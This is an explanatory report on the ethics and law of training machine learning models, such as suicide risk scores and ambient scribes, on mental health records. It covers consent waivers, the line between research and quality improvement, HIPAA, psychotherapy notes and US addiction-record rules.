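# Consent, privacy and accountability when machine learning uses mental health records

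## What a learning mental healthcare system is and why its records are sensitive

A learning mental healthcare system is a service that learns from the data collected in routine mental health care and uses what it learns in providing that care. Most of the data come from the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of a patient's diagnoses, medicines, visits and clinical notes. Services increasingly use machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Such software might estimate which patients are likely to attempt suicide, or draft a therapist's notes from a recording of the session.

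Patients gave the information in their mental health records to get treatment. Using it to build software is a secondary use, meaning any use of a record other than caring for the patient it describes. A provider planning such a use has to work out whether to ask patients for consent, what the law allows, who controls the data and who is accountable for a bad decision. These questions arise throughout medicine, but they are harder in mental health because of what the records contain and what can happen to people on the basis of them.

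### Where the idea came from

The idea took shape in general medicine. The Institute of Medicine's *The Learning Healthcare System* (2007), which summarises a workshop held by this US advisory body in July 2006, reports that doctors often did not know which treatment worked for which patient, and that the country spent about 0.1% of its health budget on finding out. Randomised trials took too long, cost too much and left doubt about whether their results held for ordinary patients, so the participants wanted to draw evidence from everyday care as well. One example came from Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, where researchers used its prescription and patient data to link the painkiller Vioxx to heart attacks. That finding contributed to the manufacturer's decision to withdraw the drug.

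The workshop's list of needs included the "notion of clinical data as a public good", and the workshop named interpretations of US privacy law among the barriers to knowledge. It therefore treated privacy as an obstacle, but someone with a psychiatric history is unlikely to see it that way. Making research part of care also blurred the line between the two, and ethicists still disagree about which projects need research safeguards.

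Mental health services have adopted the idea unevenly. England's Talking Therapies programme, which treats anxiety and depression, requires therapists to collect outcome data at every session. *Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service* describes how one of the programme's services, judged to be failing, used such data in a plan to improve. This kind of learning doesn't require machine learning. *Transforming mental health systems* concludes that putting the idea into practice "remains elusive" in Canada, where each province funds mental health care in its own way.

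### How the learning cycle runs

Kilbourne, Evans and Atkins (2021), in *Learning health systems*, describe the cycle at the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for former members of the armed forces. They divide it into three phases: data to knowledge, knowledge to performance, and performance to data. Analysts first used the service's national records to work out what raises the risk of suicide. In 2016 a programme called REACH VET began using an algorithm on those records to identify the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk, and a coordinator at each site arranged their care. Experience with such programmes then supplied questions and data for further research.

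A Dutch project took the same steps on a smaller scale. *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of a team at GGzE, an institution in Eindhoven that treats about 17,000 patients a year.

As part of patient care, ward staff write daily reports, enter diagnoses, log suicide incidents and fill in a risk questionnaire. They don't create these records with software in mind.

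The team then trained a model on the files of 5,044 patients from the end of 2015 to August 2021 to predict a suicide incident within one month. During training, the software searches past files for combinations of facts that tended to come before such an incident. These facts included age, diagnosis, number of admissions and social contacts. The team also added a measure of the mood of the daily reports, which was lower for patients who later had an incident, especially in the latest entries.

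Next, the model changes care. One proposal at GGzE was to let the algorithm choose which patients should get the time-consuming risk questionnaire. The clinical experts rejected this because the algorithm was still in development and should not replace an established tool. They instead accepted an alert that would prompt the clinician to do a questionnaire if the notes become more negative in mood and the file has no recent one. GGzE plans a small pilot and had not put the algorithm into clinical use when the study appeared in January 2026.

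The changed care produces new records, and the cycle starts again. Each alert that a clinician acts on adds a questionnaire to the file, and the team plans to retrain the algorithm regularly on such files. From the second round on, the first model affects the training data. Staff look harder at the patients it flags and so write down more about them. If the extra attention prevents a suicide attempt, the file shows a flagged patient who made no attempt, just as it would after a false alarm.

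### Three uses of machine learning

The best-known use is the risk score, a number that ranks a patient by the estimated chance of some event within a set time. When the score passes a threshold, the clinician may see a risk flag. This is a form of clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice at the time of a decision. A study of 89,957 patients aged five and over at the Mass General Brigham hospitals found that machine learning could improve on clinicians' own assessments of suicide risk, as the trade outlet Becker's Behavioral Health reported in *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds*.

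Risk scores are one kind of model that developers train on notes or on coded histories, which are the lists of diagnoses, prescriptions and visits that a record system stores as standard codes. Other such models can sort files, summarise them or search them for things that nobody coded. The GGzE team tried to use a search to find suicide incidents that staff had described in daily reports but never logged. The search performed badly. The software mishandled negations ("not feeling suicidal"), indirect phrasing and template questions that appeared in the notes whether or not the patient had said anything. Labelling even a small set of reports by hand took three days. Models trained on text also carry a distinct privacy risk called memorisation, in which a model retains facts about particular patients as well as general patterns.

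An ambient scribe is used when the clinical note is created. It records the consultation and drafts the note for the clinician to edit. It takes in everything said in the room, whereas a risk model takes in only what a clinician chose to write down.

### What sets mental health records apart

Much of a psychiatric record is free text about matters that people tell almost nobody. A good deal of it concerns patients' parents, partners and children, who have not given consent and may not know that the record exists. *Cybersecurity*, an article on the security of digital mental health services, notes that harm can follow when a leak exposes the name of an abuser whom a patient identified in therapy, and that records also contain the details of relatives listed as emergency contacts.

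An attacker obtained therapy notes from the Finnish company Vastaamo and blackmailed the patients. The breach exposed the data of 33,000 people (Looi, Allison and colleagues, 2024, *Psychotherapy electronic health record data of 33,000 breached in Finland*). *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review from September 2026, links the blackmail to one patient's suicide. Patients can't replace leaked details, such as an account of childhood abuse, the way they can replace a bank card.

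Mental health records are also less objective than most medical data. A blood sugar reading means much the same whoever takes it, but clinicians have to judge whether a patient has a personality disorder, or whether a patient who cut herself meant to die. *Stigma, Biomarkers, and Algorithmic Bias* (Walsh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2020) lists the lack of reliable biological and clinical markers among the obstacles to models in this field. At GGzE, two internal sources gave different totals for suicide incidents, partly because the medical director's office kept only the severe ones. The team also wanted to use the quality of the therapeutic relationship as a predictor, but the records had no field for it. They instead used the number of main practitioners a patient had had during the admission, knowing that this was a poor substitute.

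Stigma also makes mental health records sensitive. *Views on sharing mental health data for research purposes* reports that participants with mental illness feared losing affordable insurance, a job or custody of their children if their data got out. One man had already been refused life insurance. Participants also worried that a clinician who saw a psychiatric diagnosis might attribute a physical symptom to it and miss the real cause, an error known as diagnostic overshadowing. For these patients, wider access to the record is a risk even when every reader has permission to see it.

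Mental health care is one of the few branches of medicine in which the law commonly lets clinicians detain and treat an adult who refuses. What a patient says about wanting to die can become grounds for detention and forced treatment, so patients have more reason to fear answering honestly than they would if asked about chest pain.

### How fear of disclosure distorts the data

Some people avoid mental healthcare altogether, so the patient records used to train a model contain nothing about them. *Association between mental health-related stigma and active help-seeking*, by Schnyder, Panczak and colleagues, reviewed 27 studies of the general population. It found a modest association between attitudes and behaviour: the odds of seeking help were about a fifth lower among people with negative attitudes towards seeking it (odds ratio 0.80). Fear of a leak can also keep people away. The review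 of hospital cyberattacks found that some patients had given up therapy because they no longer trusted that it would stay confidential.

Concealment by people who are already in care looks like the larger problem. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) reports on two online surveys of US adults in 2015, with 4,510 respondents in total. The surveys covered depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. Among respondents who had had suicidal thoughts, 38% in one survey and 37% in the other had at some point avoided telling a clinician. Embarrassment was the most common reason for concealing any of the four, but in more than half of cases people also said they did not want the information in their medical record. The samples were not random, and some of these people may have told a clinician later.

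In *Non-disclosing youth* (2022), McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and had seen a mental health professional within the past year. Of these, 39% had never told that professional about the thoughts, most often because they feared it would not stay confidential. Their thoughts were milder on average, yet 28% of them had attempted suicide at some point. Those who did tell reported a better relationship with their therapist. Whether a record mentions suicidal thoughts therefore depends partly on how well patient and therapist get on, and a model cannot separate that from whether the patient had the thoughts.

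Fear of detention leads some patients to hide suicidal thoughts from their clinicians. *When the clinician becomes the manager*, a paper from October 2026, cites an earlier study of therapy clients who had hidden such thoughts. Of these clients, 70% had feared the practical consequences, mainly involuntary hospitalization, and nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. In interviews for *I just held it to myself* (2026), which concerns suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, one woman had told her therapist about the thoughts but not about her intent or plan. Another played down her thoughts of self-harm because she expected to be committed. Such half-truths are worse for a model than a blank, which can be treated as missing data, because the model is trained on the false reassurance as if it were true.

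Clinicians also leave gaps in the records. Walsh and colleagues identify under-coding, the failure to enter a known condition as a code, as another source of error. A Swiss interview study, *What's the best way to document information concerning psychiatric patients*, found widely differing attitudes to what belongs in an electronic file. It also noted that breaches like the Finnish one make both professionals and patients nervous about thorough notes. At GGzE, the rules required a risk questionnaire for every patient at least once a year, but the team found a recent one in only 21.95% of cases. Clinicians suspected that colleagues mostly filled it in when they were already worried. The form was missing more often for patients under 18, although their rate of incidents was similar. Uneven gaps like these are one way bias gets into a model.

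The cycle can plausibly make this problem worse, though this has not yet been established. A patient who learns that software reads and scores the notes has one more reason to say less.

### How the research has dealt with ethics

Researchers who built these technologies at first wrote little about ethics or law. Gooding and Kariotis (2021), in *Ethics and Law in Research on Algorithmic and Data-Driven Technology*, examined 132 empirical papers on algorithms in mental health and found that 20 (15.1%) discussed ethical implications. Half of those had a section on the subject, and the rest gave it between a sentence and about a paragraph. None discussed the law in any depth. Only four papers had involved people with experience of mental illness or mental health services in any role beyond that of research participant. One team recruited video game players for a study on predicting psychological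 disorders and did not seek ethical approval, explaining that its technology university had no committee for research on human subjects.

The figure should be interpreted with caution. Gooding and Kariotis acknowledge that researchers may have addressed ethics with a review board but left it out of their articles, as computer science journals often expect. Their search ended in February 2020, and the papers they found concern social media, smartphones, sensors and chatbots, not health records.

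*Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues (ELSI) in Mental Health Informatics* (Subbian, Galvin and colleagues, 2021), a chapter in the textbook *Mental Health Informatics*, covers artificial intelligence, health apps, data sharing, patient advocacy, genomics and the main US and European privacy laws. It appeared a year before ChatGPT, and the ethical literature has grown a good deal since. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a 2025 review, included 101 articles on chatbots and similar systems alone.

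### A provider with 50,000 patients

A hypothetical mental health provider has 50,000 patients across its outpatient clinics, psychiatric ward and substance use programme. Its managers want to train a suicide risk model on the provider's own records, so that clinicians see a flag on the files of the patients at highest risk. Because their therapists spend too many evenings typing, the managers also want to buy an ambient scribe from a vendor, an outside company that supplies software or processes records for a care provider.

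If this provider's staff fill in risk questionnaires as often as GGzE's staff did, the first plan will have a recent questionnaire for roughly 11,000 patients but not for the other 39,000. Suppose 5,000 of the patients have had suicidal thoughts in the past year. If they conceal these thoughts at the same rate as the young Australians, about 1,950 have never told the clinician treating them, and the model will train on their files as if they had not had such thoughts.

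The two plans also affect each other. The scribe will write many of the notes that the risk model scores, in its own style and with its own stock phrases. If the provider trains the model before installing the scribe, the model will have to score notes unlike any it was trained on.

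## Deciding whether a project is care, quality improvement or research

Before anyone at the hypothetical provider accesses records to build the suicide risk model, the managers have to decide whether the project is care, quality improvement or research. The same records can be used for all three. Care is what clinicians do for a particular patient. Quality improvement is a service's effort to do its existing work better, for instance by checking how often staff complete risk questionnaires. Research aims to produce knowledge that people elsewhere can use.

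Classifying the project comes first because the category determines which safeguards apply. An ethics committee, known in the US as an institutional review board (IRB), normally reviews research on people, and researchers normally need each person's consent unless the committee waives it. Quality improvement usually requires neither review nor consent. Privacy law applies separately, so a project that needs no committee review still needs a legal right to use the records.

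### The US definition of research

The Common Rule is the main US regulation on research with people. The Department of Health and Human Services publishes the current wording in *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). The rule defines research as a systematic investigation, including development, testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Almost every machine learning project is systematic and involves testing, so the classification usually depends on whether the team wants to learn something that holds beyond its own service.

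In its *Quality Improvement Activities FAQs*, HHS gives four questions to ask in order:

1. Is the activity research?
2. Does it involve human subjects?
3. Does an exemption cover it?
4. Does HHS conduct or fund it, or has the institution formally agreed to apply the rules to it?

A privately funded provider that has made no such agreement can therefore run a project that is plainly research without Common Rule review, although other laws or its own policy may still require review. The guidance is not binding and predates the 2018 revision, but HHS says it still reflects the department's general thinking.

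A human subject is a living individual whom the researcher interacts with or intervenes on, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains, uses, analyses or generates. Medical records count as private information. Because the definition covers only living people, the rule does not apply to the records of patients who died by suicide, though privacy law may still protect them. Those records may be the most informative ones for a suicide model. Research on records that the team cannot readily link to a person also involves no human subjects, so it needs neither committee review nor consent under this rule.

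According to HHS, hospitals are not doing research when they adopt a procedure already known to reduce prescription errors and then check charts to see whether errors fell. A team may be doing research if it introduces an untested intervention partly to establish scientific evidence of how well it works. Plans to publish don't determine whether a project is research, since people also publish accounts of projects that aren't research, and some research is never published.

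### When a committee can waive consent

Research on identifiable records does not always require asking every patient. Under the Common Rule, a committee may waive consent if it finds and documents that:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk;
2. the team could not practicably do it without the waiver;
3. if it uses identifiable information, the team could not practicably do it without that information;
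4. the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare; and
5. subjects will receive further relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

The older HHS guidance lists only four of these conditions. The newer condition, on identifiable information, appears in documents that hospital committees now use, such as Prisma Health's *Consent Waiver Guidance* (2022). Under this condition, a team that could train its model on de-identified records cannot get a waiver to use identifiable ones for convenience. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has its own rules for clinical investigations. Its *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent for Minimal Risk* (2023) also allows waivers for these investigations, under the same five conditions.

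Minimal risk means that the likelihood and size of the expected harm are no greater than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The main danger in research using records is disclosure. A leak may be very unlikely, but the blackmail of Vastaamo's patients shows how much harm leaked therapy notes can cause. A committee that routinely treats record research as minimal risk should reconsider when the records are psychiatric free text.

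### Where the UK draws the line

The UK separates research from service evaluation, which judges how well a current service works. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, offers an online tool with three questions: whether the project randomises participants, whether its protocol moves anyone's care away from accepted standards, and whether the team seeks generalisable findings. Answering yes to any of them suggests that the project is research.

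A project in Nottingham shows how much room for judgement this leaves. *ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets National Health Service (NHS) staff ask questions about their patients in plain English, which a language model turns into database queries. In the trial, 128 staff used it in practices covering 148,319 patients. One mental health manager asked for the weights of patients on the register of serious mental illness. The language model only wrote the queries and a separate system ran them, so the model never had access to patient data.

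The team classed the work as service evaluation using anonymised, routinely collected data. It cited the authority's guidelines in concluding that the work needed neither committee approval nor patients' consent. The risk to patients looks low, but the label is debatable. The team compared several versions of the software on three test sets, had research council funding and proposed the design as an example for future systems elsewhere, which suggests an interest in generalisable findings. In the US the same project might count as research and still need no review, because the researchers had only de-identified access to the records.

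### An Australian tool that was both care and research

A mental health clinic in Australia treated the use of one piece of software as care and the study of that use as research. *Examining clinician choice to follow-up (or not) on automated notifications* (Thorpe, Strobel and Bidargaddi, 2023) describes clinical decision support software that used national insurance claims to detect when patients might have stopped their medication. Two clinicians used it to monitor 354 patients. The My Health Records Act 2012 allowed them to open patients' records through the software to provide care, without explicit consent. The study of how they responded to the alerts was research, so it went to an ethics committee, and the two clinicians gave informed consent.

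The law thus allowed the team to monitor 354 people without asking them, while the two professionals doing the monitoring had a choice. This reading of the rules is coherent, since the study examined the clinicians' decisions, but it fits less well with what patients might care about. Thorpe and colleagues note that people stop psychiatric medication for valid and well-considered reasons. When staff could not reach a patient after an alert, they contacted others, including the patient's family doctor, pharmacist or housing provider. Someone who had deliberately stopped a drug might well have wanted a say in whether staff contacted these people.

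### A framework that drops the distinction

Some ethicists object to the distinction between research and care itself. In *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013) argue that it overprotects patients from harmless learning while leaving them underprotected from untested care. Concerns about research oversight almost halted the expansion of a programme that prevented bloodstream infections in intensive care and saved thousands of lives. Yet hospitals often introduce new practices, including software that supports clinical decisions, without systematically checking their effects.

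"An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System" proposes assessing every "learning activity" against the same seven obligations, whatever its label. Four protect the patients and clinicians involved: respect patients' rights and dignity, respect clinicians' judgement, give each patient optimal care, and avoid imposing nonclinical risks such as loss of privacy or work. The fifth is to address unjust inequalities, which includes a presumption against projects whose burdens fall mainly on disadvantaged people. The sixth requires professionals and institutions to keep learning from care. The seventh, which departs most from tradition, requires patients to contribute to that learning.

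Faden and colleagues give two grounds for the patient's duty. First, everyone has an interest in good, affordable care, and no system can produce the knowledge this requires without nearly universal participation. Second, patients benefit from what was learned from earlier patients' records, so they owe something in return, even if they pay fees or taxes. The duty probably covers reviews of de-identified records if the project is likely to improve care and the data are secure, but it doesn't cover a randomised trial of an experimental device, which would need express consent.

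On this view, autonomy mainly means letting people shape the basic course of their lives, so a service may settle many small matters without asking patients, such as how often to repeat a simple blood test. It must still tell patients that learning goes on all the time, publish its projects, and seek consent whenever a project might worsen care or add burdens.

The framework is more useful for criticising a decision than for making one, because it doesn't rank its seven obligations and leaves the rules for when consent is necessary to later work. A provider still needs the legal classification, but can use the framework to find risks that the classification misses.

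### What critics say about risk and trust

Many ethicists who write about pragmatic trials, which test treatments under ordinary clinical conditions, also doubt the distinction between research and care. *Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials*, a review of 36 articles, found that the majority view rejected it. Those who reject it argue that separate rules for research make sense only if taking part is riskier or less beneficial than ordinary care, which they claim is not the case in these trials.

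Kim (2018), in *Ethical issues in pragmatic trials of "standard-of-care" interventions*, disputes that premise, arguing that comparing two accepted treatments doesn't automatically carry minimal risk. The average added risk is the change in the share of patients who get the riskier treatment, multiplied by the difference in risk between the two. Kim points out that this is minimal if the treatments look about equally risky beforehand, or if patients receive them in similar proportions inside and outside the trial.

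Kim's example is a trial of antibiotics to prevent a recurring skin infection. Four smaller trials had already suggested that the antibiotics might help, and guidelines recommended them. A patient whose clinic routinely prescribed them would have had a 50% chance of going without them in the trial. Some choices also depend on personal values. Two operations for breast cancer may be about equally good overall, yet one may be more disfiguring, and a patient assigned to one by chance loses a decision she would expect to make. Kim concludes that such trials can call for more attention to consent than usual.

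This is a strong objection to treating all comparisons of usual care as harmless, though it does not rule out waivers in particular cases. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* makes the opposing case that where clinicians already choose between treatments arbitrarily, randomisation only replaces one arbitrary choice with another that researchers can learn from.

*Transparency and choice in learning healthcare systems* (Botkin, 2018) is mainly about public trust. US researchers can lawfully use patients' data without telling them if the data are de-identified or the researchers get a waiver. Most patients don't know this happens. Botkin accepts that the practice is low-risk and ethically defensible, but shows how trust can collapse when people find out. Members of the Havasupai tribe gave samples to Arizona State University for what they understood to be diabetes research. Other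 researchers then used the samples to study mental illness and ancient migration. The tribe sued, the university settled, and many Native people became less willing to take part in research.

In Minnesota and Texas, parents sued over the storage and research use of their newborns' blood samples, and millions of stored samples were destroyed. In 2014 Congress required parental consent, even where an ethics committee would have waived it, and nearly all such research stopped. Legal compliance was not enough to protect the data in these controversies, though they cannot establish how often secrecy backfires. Botkin wants health systems to notify every patient and let people opt out, for quality improvement as well as research. The opt-out is his main disagreement with Faden and colleagues, who also want patients informed but would make contributing a condition of being a patient in a learning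 system. Botkin supports the opt-out with research on public attitudes and the experience of BioVU, Vanderbilt University's store of leftover blood samples linked to medical records. More than 90% of people Vanderbilt surveyed supported an opt-out, and about 15% of patients used it.

### Patients treated under compulsion or harmed by services

The duty to contribute is hardest to defend for people treated against their will. Contributing can fairly be a condition of being a patient only if people can decline to be patients, and detained patients can't. The argument from reciprocity is also weaker for them, because they did not seek the supposed benefit and may have experienced it as an injury.

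Faden and colleagues support that argument with a line from David Hume, the 18th-century philosopher, about owing something to society in return for its benefits. Hume goes on to ask, in the same essay, "Of Suicide", whether someone who withdraws from society altogether is still bound, so he treats the duty as one that can lapse.

The appeal to a common interest is more convincing. Detained patients have as much reason as anyone to want to know which wards use restraint least. If services leave out detained patients' records, the evidence will come from people with milder illnesses and more trust in their clinicians. Faden and colleagues also want services to study and correct disrespectful care, such as when emergency staff treat sickle-cell patients in severe pain as drug seekers. But that is the services' obligation, and it doesn't follow that the people they mistreated owe them data.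 *Genomic testing in healthcare* adds that respect for patients includes making sure services put the resulting knowledge into practice. Someone harmed by a service has little reason to contribute data until the service acts on what it learns.

The project's purpose therefore matters. It is reasonable to use detained patients' de-identified records in a review that aims to reduce restraint. The case for using their data in a suicide model that might lead to more detentions is much weaker, because the model could harm them. Turning to a surrogate does not solve the problem, because the framework gives surrogates a role when patients lack the capacity to decide, and detained patients can still have that capacity.

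### One model in four activities

The hypothetical provider could take its suicide model through four activities. The table assumes that the provider has agreed to apply the Common Rule.

| Activity | Effect on care | Likely classification | Consent if it is research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on past records | None | Quality improvement if only for local use; research if meant to inform others | Waiver likely |
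| Silent trial run, with scores hidden from clinicians | None, unless someone acts on a score | Same test as for training | Waiver plausible, with a plan for urgent cases |
| Live alert | Clinicians may question, treat or detain a patient | Quality improvement, or research if the team is gathering scientific evidence on an untested alert | Depends on the risk from acting on alerts |
| Randomised comparison of alerts | Chance decides which alert, if any, the clinician sees | Usually research and a clinical trial | Waiver possible only if the added risk is minimal |

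A waiver is likely for the training stage because contacting 50,000 current and former patients would be very difficult. The committee should still ask why de-identified records would not be enough.

The silent run creates new information about patients, because it attaches a risk score to each named person. That score is identifiable private information generated by the team, so a silent run done as research involves human subjects even though nobody speaks to them. It also leaves staff with a list of people whom the model ranks as likely to attempt suicide. The provider needs to decide beforehand whether anyone will look at that list, and what they must do if they see an alarming score.

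Once the alert goes live, the review requirements can discourage providers from measuring whether it works. A provider that switches it on and never measures the results can call it an operational change, while one that collects outcomes to find out whether it works may need committee review. Patients face the same untested software either way, but they are safer with the provider that collects outcomes.

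The risk of a randomised comparison depends on when it happens. Suppose an alert flags 500 patients to clinicians and reduces their chance of a suicide attempt from 5% to 4%. If the alert already runs for everyone, a trial that turns it off for half of them would lead to about 2.5 extra attempts on average. If the provider randomises during the launch, the trial doesn't take the alert away from anyone, because nobody has it yet. Comparing two designs of the same alert, as researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center have done, also avoids withholding it from anyone.

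The provider should reconsider how it has classified the project whenever scores become visible to clinicians, care starts to be assigned at random, or the team decides to offer its findings or software to others. Under the University of Illinois' *Quality Improvement/Quality Assurance* guidance, a local project that grows into research on people needs committee review at that point. A committee's approval of a study of the model does not cover the model's permanent use in care.

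### When research goes by another name

Teams have reasons to avoid calling a project research, since review takes time and a committee may reject it. Faden and colleagues warn that teams therefore redesign projects to make them less likely to count as research, even when the new design is less rigorous. The provider could do this by dropping its comparison group and turning the alert on everywhere. It would then expose every flagged patient to an untested intervention and have little chance of finding out whether the intervention helped.

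Other teams change only the words they use to describe a project. Edgewood, a US college, advises people running quality improvement projects to avoid the words "research" and "study" and to write "project" or "proposal" instead. This advice is reasonable if the project really is quality improvement. But the same edits would make a clinical trial look like routine improvement work without changing what happens to its participants.

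A reviewer should therefore look at the design. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *IRB Quality Improvement* guidance lists several signs of research:

- randomisation or another standard research design;
- a fixed protocol, with a rigid goal, method, population and time period;
- money from a research agency or from an outside body with a commercial interest in the results;
- a delay before anyone puts the results to use; and
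- more than minimal risk to participants.

None of these signs is conclusive alone, but several together are stronger evidence. A hospital may, for example, randomise reminder letters only to see which version its own patients answer. It also helps to compare the committee form with the grant application and the vendor's contract, because a team that promises a funder new scientific knowledge can't plausibly tell the committee that it only wants to improve one clinic.

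The reviewer can also ask what the team would do if the alert seemed to be failing after a month. A team focused on improving its own service would want to change it or switch it off. If the team would rather keep the alert unchanged until it had data from enough patients for a statistically clear answer, the project is probably research.

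## Establishing the legal right to use the records

After the managers classify the suicide model, they need permission under privacy law to use the records. That law often applies different rules to different parts of the same file.

The provider can work through the file in four steps:

1. List every type of data the project will touch, noting who wrote it and which programme or vendor holds it.
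2. Find the rule for each type and each use. Training a model, scoring current patients and sending data to a vendor are separate uses.
3. Record the permission that the provider relies on, any condition attached to it, and the date someone last checked the legal text.
4. Separate or exclude whatever has no permission before the data reach the people building the model.

The third step includes a date because the law keeps changing. The US rules on addiction treatment records changed in practice in February 2026, and most of the European rules on reusing health data don't apply until 2029.

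### What HIPAA permits without asking patients

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule covers identifiable health information held by care providers, insurers and their contractors. HHS's *Uses and Disclosures for Treatment, Payment, and Health Care Operations* explains that the rule generally prohibits using this information without the patient's authorisation, a signed form with required contents, but makes exceptions where the prohibition would needlessly interfere with good care.

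The broadest exception is for treatment, payment and health care operations. A provider may use records for its own activities of these three kinds without asking anyone, according to *Uses and disclosures to carry out treatment, payment, or health care operations* in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online copy of federal regulations (text current to 16 July 2026).

Live scoring that helps clinicians care for the patient being scored fits under treatment. Where training fits is less clear, because the definition of operations in the eCFR includes quality improvement, population-based work to improve health, and care coordination, but doesn't mention machine learning. A model built to improve the provider's own care fits reasonably well under quality improvement, as long as generalisable knowledge is not the primary purpose. The Common Rule's test doesn't depend on the primary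 purpose, so a project with both aims could be classified differently under HIPAA and the Common Rule, and the provider should record its classification under each.

Even when a provider has permission to use records for operations, it must make reasonable efforts to use only the minimum necessary for the purpose. A data team can't justify using every field just because any of them might turn out to be predictive. The provider also can't use records in a way that conflicts with the privacy notice it gives patients.

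Pooling data with a neighbouring hospital is harder. A provider may disclose records for another organisation's quality improvement only if both organisations have or had a relationship with the patient and the records concern that relationship. Two hospitals that want to train a joint model on all their patients would usually need some other permission.

A vendor that handles identifiable records for the provider is a "business associate" and needs a written contract. The contract must set out what the vendor may do, bind its subcontractors to the same limits, and require the vendor to report unauthorised uses. It generally can't allow the vendor to do anything the provider could not, except for the vendor's own management and administration, or to combine several clients' data to analyse those clients' operations. Training a product for sale to other customers is hard to fit into either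 exception.

When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the information it still holds "in any form", if feasible. The regulation doesn't address trained models. If a vendor's model has memorised facts about patients, deleting the source files may not be enough.

### When research needs an authorisation or a waiver

If the project is research, HIPAA requires the provider to have each patient's authorisation or a documented waiver, whoever funds the research. A privately funded provider that falls outside the Common Rule still has to meet this requirement.

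An ethics committee can grant the waiver, and so can a privacy board, a panel that HIPAA allows for this purpose. The board needs members with varied backgrounds, at least one of them unconnected to the provider and the research, and nobody with a conflict of interest may review the project. According to eCFR's *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree*, the committee or board must find that:

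- the use involves no more than minimal risk to privacy;
- the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver; and
- it could not practicably go ahead without the identifiable information.

The first finding requires a plan to protect identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as possible, and written assurances against reuse. These conditions overlap with the Common Rule's but are narrower, because they concern privacy rather than the wider welfare of the people studied. One committee can consider both sets together.

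A researcher may look through records without a waiver to prepare a protocol, if the information is necessary for that purpose and none of it leaves the provider. The provider's team could therefore count the past suicide attempts in the records before it applies for anything.

HIPAA protects patients' records for 50 years after death, but researchers can use them without an authorisation or waiver. They must state that they need the information and will use it only for research on people who have died, and must supply proof of death if the provider asks. The Common Rule doesn't cover people who have died, so a study of past suicides can be fairly simple to approve, though not for any psychotherapy notes or addiction treatment records in the files.

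If the team does ask patients for permission, the authorisation must describe in plain language the information to be disclosed, who will disclose it, who will receive it, the purpose and when the permission ends. The patient gets a copy and can later revoke the authorisation in writing, except to the extent that the provider has already acted on it. After a revocation, the provider presumably has to leave the patient's records out of the next round of training. It is less clear whether the provider must also withdraw a model it has already trained.

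### Why psychotherapy notes are different

HIPAA treats most mental health information like other health information. The exception is psychotherapy notes, which a therapist writes about the content of sessions and keeps separate from the rest of the record. The definition excludes medication, session times, the type and frequency of treatment, test results, and summaries of the diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan, prognosis and progress.

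An ordinary progress note, the entry a clinician makes in the main record to document a visit, gets no special protection under HIPAA, however intimate it is. HHS says HIPAA treats psychotherapy notes differently because they are particularly sensitive and because they are the therapist's personal notes, which other people typically don't need for care or billing.

How much protection a patient gets therefore depends on where the therapist writes things down. *Ethical and Clinical Issues in Integrated Care Settings* (2017) reports that the American Psychiatric Association recommends keeping certain material in the separate notes, including intimate personal facts, fantasies and dreams, sensitive information about other people in the patient's life, and the therapist's own hypotheses. This material stays out of a model trained on the main record only if the therapist follows that advice rather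 than typing everything into progress notes.

A provider needs the patient's authorisation for almost any use of psychotherapy notes. HHS confirms that this includes sending them to another clinician treating the same patient. The therapist who wrote the notes may use them for treatment without authorisation. Other exceptions are narrow and include serious and imminent threats, investigations of the therapist and lawsuits brought by the patient.

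One of the exceptions lets a provider use psychotherapy notes in "its own training programs". The text describes these as programs in which students, trainees and practitioners learn counselling under supervision, so the exception doesn't cover training software.

A research waiver doesn't remove the need for an authorisation to use psychotherapy notes either, because the regulation lists the provisions that can override that need and the research provision is not among them. Read literally, the regulation requires an authorisation even to de-identify the notes, since that is also a use of them. A provider that hasn't asked patients for this authorisation should leave the notes out. If it does ask, it needs a separate form, because it can't combine this authorisation with one for other records.

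### Addiction treatment records under Part 2

Part 2 records are US substance use treatment records protected by the federal rule 42 CFR Part 2. HHS says the protection responds to the concern that discrimination and fear of prosecution deter people from entering treatment.

*Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records* (eCFR, current to 10 June 2026) covers federally assisted programmes that present themselves as offering substance use treatment. Federal assistance includes taking part in Medicare, holding a federal registration to dispense controlled drugs used in the treatment, and having tax-exempt status, so a methadone programme will nearly always qualify.

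In a general medical facility, the rule can apply to a single unit. A specialist mental health provider may not count as one, so the hypothetical provider should get legal advice on whether the rule covers only its substance use programme or the whole organisation.

Unlike HIPAA, Part 2 requires the patient's written consent for most uses, including treatment and operations. *Ensuring Compliance with the Part 2 Final Rule*, a guide by the law firm Mintz, notes that programmes previously had to get a separate consent for each disclosure. Under amendments that HHS announced in February 2024, a patient can now sign one consent covering all future treatment, payment and operations. The form must explain that recipients may pass the records on and what happens if the patient refuses to sign. The consent needs no expiry date, but the patient can revoke it in writing.

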